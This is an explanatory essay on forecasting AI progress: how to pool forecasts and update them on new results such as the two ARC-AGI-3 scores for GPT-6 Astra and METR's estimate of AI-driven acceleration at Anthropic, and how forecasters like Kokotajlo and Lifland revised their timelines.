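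Where people work seems to affect their view. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that AI improving itself was possible, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies. The sample is small and the interviews predate the models of 2026, so the study can't show whether the company researchers were better informed or just had more to gain from believing in their systems.

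### Combining the forecasts

People who want a single number can pool several forecasts of the same event. The choice of method matters when the forecasts are far apart. The table shows three methods applied to two sets of forecasts that differ only in their lowest forecast.

| Method | 10%, 30%, 80% | 0.1%, 30%, 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40% | 37% |
| Median | 30% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 37% | 11% |

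To calculate the last row, we turn each probability into odds, multiply the odds, take the cube root (because there are three forecasts) and turn the result back into a probability. For the first set, the odds are 0.11, 0.43 and 4. Their product is 0.19, the cube root is 0.575, and 0.575 / 1.575 is about 37%.

The median is the safest choice if one forecaster may have misread the question, because a single wild answer hardly affects it. The geometric mean gives much more weight to a forecaster who is nearly certain. This helps if that forecaster knows something the others don't, but here one careless "0.1%" lowers the result from 37% to 11%.

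Pooling improves accuracy because people's mistakes partly cancel. If the event happens, the first three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, an average of 0.45, while their mean of 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.25 and the mean forecast scores 0.16. In both cases the mean forecast beats the average score by about 0.09, which is the variance of the three forecasts, though it may not beat the best of them.

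Combining forecasts helps less when they share the same mistakes. The AI Futures Project estimates when the automated coder will arrive in three ways, from uplift, revenue and time horizons, and combines the results. Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three, so his results are worth less than three separate forecasts. He found it striking that the methods "independently" gave him nearly the same date, but the group admits that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

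A pooled number can also hide how uncertain the forecasters are. In LEAP, about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If these halves are equal variances, a reader with no reason to prefer one expert should use a range about 1.4 (√2) times as wide as a typical expert's.

Averaging is most misleading when forecasters believe in incompatible models. Suppose half of a panel thinks AI will speed up its own development and gives AGI a median date of 2029, while the other half thinks it won't and gives 2061. The average is 2045, but both halves may think AGI is unlikely to arrive near that year. A government that planned for 2045 would be 16 years too late if the first group is right and 16 years early if the second is.

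It is better to keep the two models separate and state how much weight each deserves. A reader who gives each model a 50% weight can average their probabilities for every year, which produces peaks around 2029 and 2061. The reader should also ask each group what it expects in the next year. If their answers are nearly the same, that year's events will give little reason to change the weights.

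## How should a forecast change when a new capability appears?

A new result should change a forecast only if it was more likely under one of the competing hypotheses than under another. An impressive result that everyone expected is weak evidence, and a modest one can be strong evidence if only one side expected it. A forecaster can work through four steps:

1. Establish what the test measured and under what conditions.
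2. Work out how probable the result was under each hypothesis, preferably from forecasts that people wrote down beforehand.
3. Multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio.
4. Change only the forecasts that depend on which hypothesis is right.

### Two scores on the same day

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so 62.7% is not simply the share of games Astra solved.

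The scores differ mainly because of the harness, the software around the model during the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
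|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

Many news stories compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage did too. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with the newer model's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement.

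The Standard score is better for comparing models, because every company's model plays under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter score is better for predicting what customers can do with OpenAI's own tools. In July, OpenAI had argued for its preferred settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Switching on the two memory features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's results with Astra support OpenAI's point. But OpenAI investigated the harness because it was puzzled by Sol's low score, and a company has less reason to investigate a score that seems too high.

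A forecast about ARC-AGI-3 should name the harness in its resolution criteria, because "a model will score over 90%" came true that day on one harness but not on the other.

### A worked example with time horizons

Suppose two forecasters disagree about how fast AI's time horizon is growing. One thinks it doubles every four months, which would make it 8 times as long after a year. The other thinks it doubles every seven months, which would make it about 3.3 times as long. A reader gives each view a 50% chance and waits a year for the result.

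Neither forecaster expects to be exactly right. Assume that the natural logarithm of the actual growth follows a normal distribution around each prediction, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Growth should then be within a factor of about 1.65 of the prediction roughly two-thirds of the time. The likelihood of growth by a factor of *g* is proportional to

exp(−(ln *g* − *m*)² / (2 × 0.5²))

where *m* is ln 8 = 2.08 for the faster hypothesis and ln 3.3 = 1.19 for the slower one.

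If the time horizon grows by a factor of 5 (ln 5 = 1.61), the formula gives 0.64 for the faster hypothesis and 0.70 for the slower one, a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. If it grows by a factor of 10 (ln 10 = 2.30), the formula gives 0.91 and 0.083, a ratio of about 11.

| Growth in a year | Likelihood ratio, faster to slower | New chance that the faster hypothesis is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.15 | 13% |
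| 5 times | 0.9 | 48% |
| 8 times | 4.9 | 83% |
| 10 times | 11 | 92% |

Fivefold growth in a year is about equally likely under either view, so it should hardly change the reader's mind, even though it would make headlines.

The 11 to 1 ratio also depends on the assumed error. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, tenfold growth would favour the faster hypothesis by only 1.8 to 1. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 61 hours, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.64. If the growth figure were that uncertain, the ratio would be about 4 to 1. This uncertainty makes recent time horizons weaker evidence than their steep rise suggests.

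The reader's other forecasts should change only to the extent that they depend on the growth rate. Suppose the reader thinks AI has a 60% chance of replacing an AI company's programmers by 2029 if the faster hypothesis is right and a 20% chance if the slower one is. Tenfold growth raises the overall probability from 40% to 57%. Suppose the reader also thinks a large fall in employment by 2030 has a 12% chance under the faster hypothesis and a 10% chance under the slower one. Tenfold growth then raises that forecast only from 11% to about 12%.

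A result can also support one forecast of fast progress and count against a faster one. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. This favours a four-month doubling time over a seven-month one. But he had also taken seriously an argument for much faster progress, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, which was evidence against that faster scenario.

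### Why a forecaster can't plan to change her mind

A coherent forecaster's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. Suppose she gives an event a 40% chance and thinks AI has a 30% chance of passing an upcoming test. If a pass would raise her forecast to 61%, a failure has to lower it to 31%, because (0.3 × 61%) + (0.7 × 31%) = 40%. If she expects her forecast to average 50% after the test, she should forecast 50% now.

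She can still know which direction is more likely. In this example, she has a 70% chance of lowering her forecast, but a move upwards would be larger. She can also generally expect to become more certain. AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should, on average, narrow its range of dates. But the range could easily widen, especially if progress looked slower, because the probability would then spread over more years.

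The rule applies to probabilities, but median dates can drift in a predictable direction. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in each of the next three years. Her median is 2030. If 2027 passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, her median moves to 2031. She had an 80% chance of making that revision, balanced by a 20% chance that AGI would arrive in 2027. So a slightly later median doesn't always mean that the forecaster has seen other evidence of slower progress.

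A long run of revisions in one direction suggests a forecaster is reacting too little to each piece of evidence. Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project is a good example because the group has published his AGI medians, along with Daniel Kokotajlo's, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
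| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, by 29 years in total. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. That is suspicious but not proof, since at least one of a few dozen well-known forecasters would probably have such a run by luck. The evidence also kept surprising people. Lifland wrote in 2022 that he had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU. But he thinks his change in mid-2024 was partly due to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Their opinions are evidence, but if they had formed them from data he had already used, he was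 counting that data twice.

Anyone who had extrapolated from Lifland's previous run of changes would have been wrong about the next one, which moved his median four years further into the future between April and November 2025.

### What moved forecasts in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, forecasters pushed back some of their dates because they had corrected their own work. Lifland moved to 2033 because of errors in the group's model and evidence that AI was slowing some developers down, then to 2035 after early results from a new model. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 mainly because of an argument about the gaps between benchmark scores and real work. He moved to the end of 2029 after talking to Greenblatt, and to 2030 because events were running behind *AI 2027*.

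In April 2026, AI Futures Project moved its medians for an automated coder and for AGI earlier again, by about a year and a half. The group had added new models to its data and concluded that the time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months, instead of every five and a half. It also cited rapid growth in sales of Claude Code.

Kokotajlo also made a change that relied more on judgement. He had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, and he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Opus 4.6 was also among the models the group used to estimate the doubling time, so a single model changed two of the forecast's inputs. That may be reasonable if its score and its usefulness are separate evidence, but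 they probably overlap.

Larger groups have changed their forecasts less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel in summer 2025 how important AI would be by 2040, and repeated the question in April and May 2026. The question uses a ten-level scale, where level 7 is the technology of a decade, level 8 the technology of a century and level 9 the technology of a millennium.

| Group | 2025 average | 2026 average | Change |
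|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Some participants changed their answers by more than these small averages. While 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down by more than that. Some of this may be noise, since people often answer the same question differently nine months later. The superforecasters halved their distance from the experts, as one would expect if they had been too cautious before, but a single revision isn't enough to show that they were.

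The panel's short-term forecasts soon looked too low. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest 80% time horizon was about 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts' forecast implied the horizon would double about every seven months. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours by the end of the year. But the new figure doesn't mean AI's ability doubled in 18 days. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so the panelists could have expected METR to add a much stronger model soon. They may have been too cautious about progress, or just assumed the survey's starting figure was up to date.

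Over a similar period, Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for the "first general AI system" later, from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026. The expected wait therefore stayed at roughly six years. Part of the shift comes from time passing without AGI, so it is weak evidence that the forecasters thought progress had slowed.

### The revisions of November 2026

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

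Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central result, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate.

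The measurement is limited to "well specified tasks", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* points out. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and with the evidence redacted, outsiders can't check how it chose between them. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

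The result surprised even people who expected fast progress. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 times by November. Such an unlikely result suggests that something in the model is wrong, but it doesn't show what. Lifland and colleagues tried several explanations and reached no strong conclusion.

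They also filtered the model's simulated futures, keeping only those that match the 1.7. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. This method is weak because it relies on a few unusual simulations from a model that has just failed. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't have this problem, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

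A forecaster who treated METR's estimate of 1.7 as exact would also change her forecast too much. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. Suppose she had expected AI to speed up progress 1.25 times, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. If METR's estimate is as uncertain as that range suggests, and the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, her new central estimate should be about 1.4. That is a large change, but only a little over a third of the way to 1.7 on the same scale.

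Some people thought the forecasters should have revised their forecasts sooner. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi argued that anyone making a major revision must have misjudged the situation before. He pointed out that Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. This is a good argument against forecasters who ignored that figure, but an outside check on a company's claim is also new evidence. He also noted that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found what they were hoping to find. In a later post, he worried that some people were now overreacting.

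Naam thinks forecasts should move in the opposite direction, because of data on OpenAI's internal tasks and similar data from Google. Naam and METR could both be right about what they measured. METR's result is evidence that scores on clear tasks will keep rising quickly, and Naam's data indicate that ordinary work will benefit more slowly. A superhuman AI researcher would need to do both kinds of work, so a forecast of when one will arrive has to account for both findings.

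### Moving the goalposts and reading too much into a success

If a failure would have lowered someone's forecast, a success has to raise it. This follows from the rule about expected revisions. For example, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who cited that score as evidence that AI can't adapt to unfamiliar problems has to count Astra's 62.7% on the same harness as evidence that it can, instead of deciding afterwards that the benchmark never mattered.

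Repeating an objection made before the result is not moving the goalposts. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and it repeated this in September. It had also expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games the AI could solve. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported that its expectation had been wrong.

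The opposite mistake is to treat one success as evidence of a general ability. How much a success should change a forecast depends on how many tasks the developer tried. Suppose a weak system can do 5% of the tasks in a field and a strong one can do half. If the developer picks one task in advance and the system succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of the strong system. But if the developer tries 20 tasks and publicises any success, even the weak system has a 64% chance of producing at least one (assuming the attempts are independent). The strong system almost certainly will, so the ratio is only about 1.6.

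An ability can also be real but narrow. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore manage 240-hour tasks when they are easy to check, but only four- to six-hour tasks in typical company work. Someone who sees it complete a month-long programming task should revise their forecast for similar tasks a lot, but their forecast for the average engineer's job much less.

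A threshold fixed in advance makes both mistakes harder. In July 2026, Anthropic defined "dramatic acceleration" under its safety policy as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's findings with this definition and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That conclusion is still open to dispute, because METR's estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2 and its interval extends well to either side. But neither Anthropic nor its critics can choose a new threshold to suit the result.

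### Deciding beforehand what a result would mean

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else happens first. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. They then asked how their answers would change if AI reached certain milestones.

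METR defined the threefold speedup as effective compute growing by at least the same factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Their forecasts would be 20.5% and 18% if AI first outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects.

The superforecasters' answers imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for success at month-long projects, while the experts' answers imply a ratio of about 1. Such a success would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together, mostly because the superforecasters would change theirs. A superforecaster who wrote down 18% would be inconsistent to later dismiss the result as just another benchmark, as would an expert who wrote down 20.5% and then called it proof that progress is about to explode.

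The same answers also show what a failure should do. If the superforecasters had thought AI had a 20% chance of succeeding at the projects, their forecast without that success would have to be about 5.5%, since (0.2 × 18%) + (0.8 × 5.5%) = 8%. (As with LEAP's medians, this is only approximate.)

METR also asked about RE-Bench, whose tasks take people about a day. Both groups said they would learn little from a score above human level, because many of them already expected one by 2027. One participant called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario". Another thought developers would end up training models for the test, even if unintentionally.

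On other questions, evidence about AI research would not settle the disagreement. METR asked about four extreme events, including unprecedented changes in energy use and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median forecasts were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts when told to assume a threefold speedup, but the gap remained. The superforecasters doubted that faster AI progress would overcome physical barriers and human intervention, so they would need evidence about those obstacles to change their minds.

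The survey had 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily change in a larger survey. METR's finding that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast doesn't resolve the question either, because it is below the threefold threshold and is based on a benchmark index instead of effective compute.
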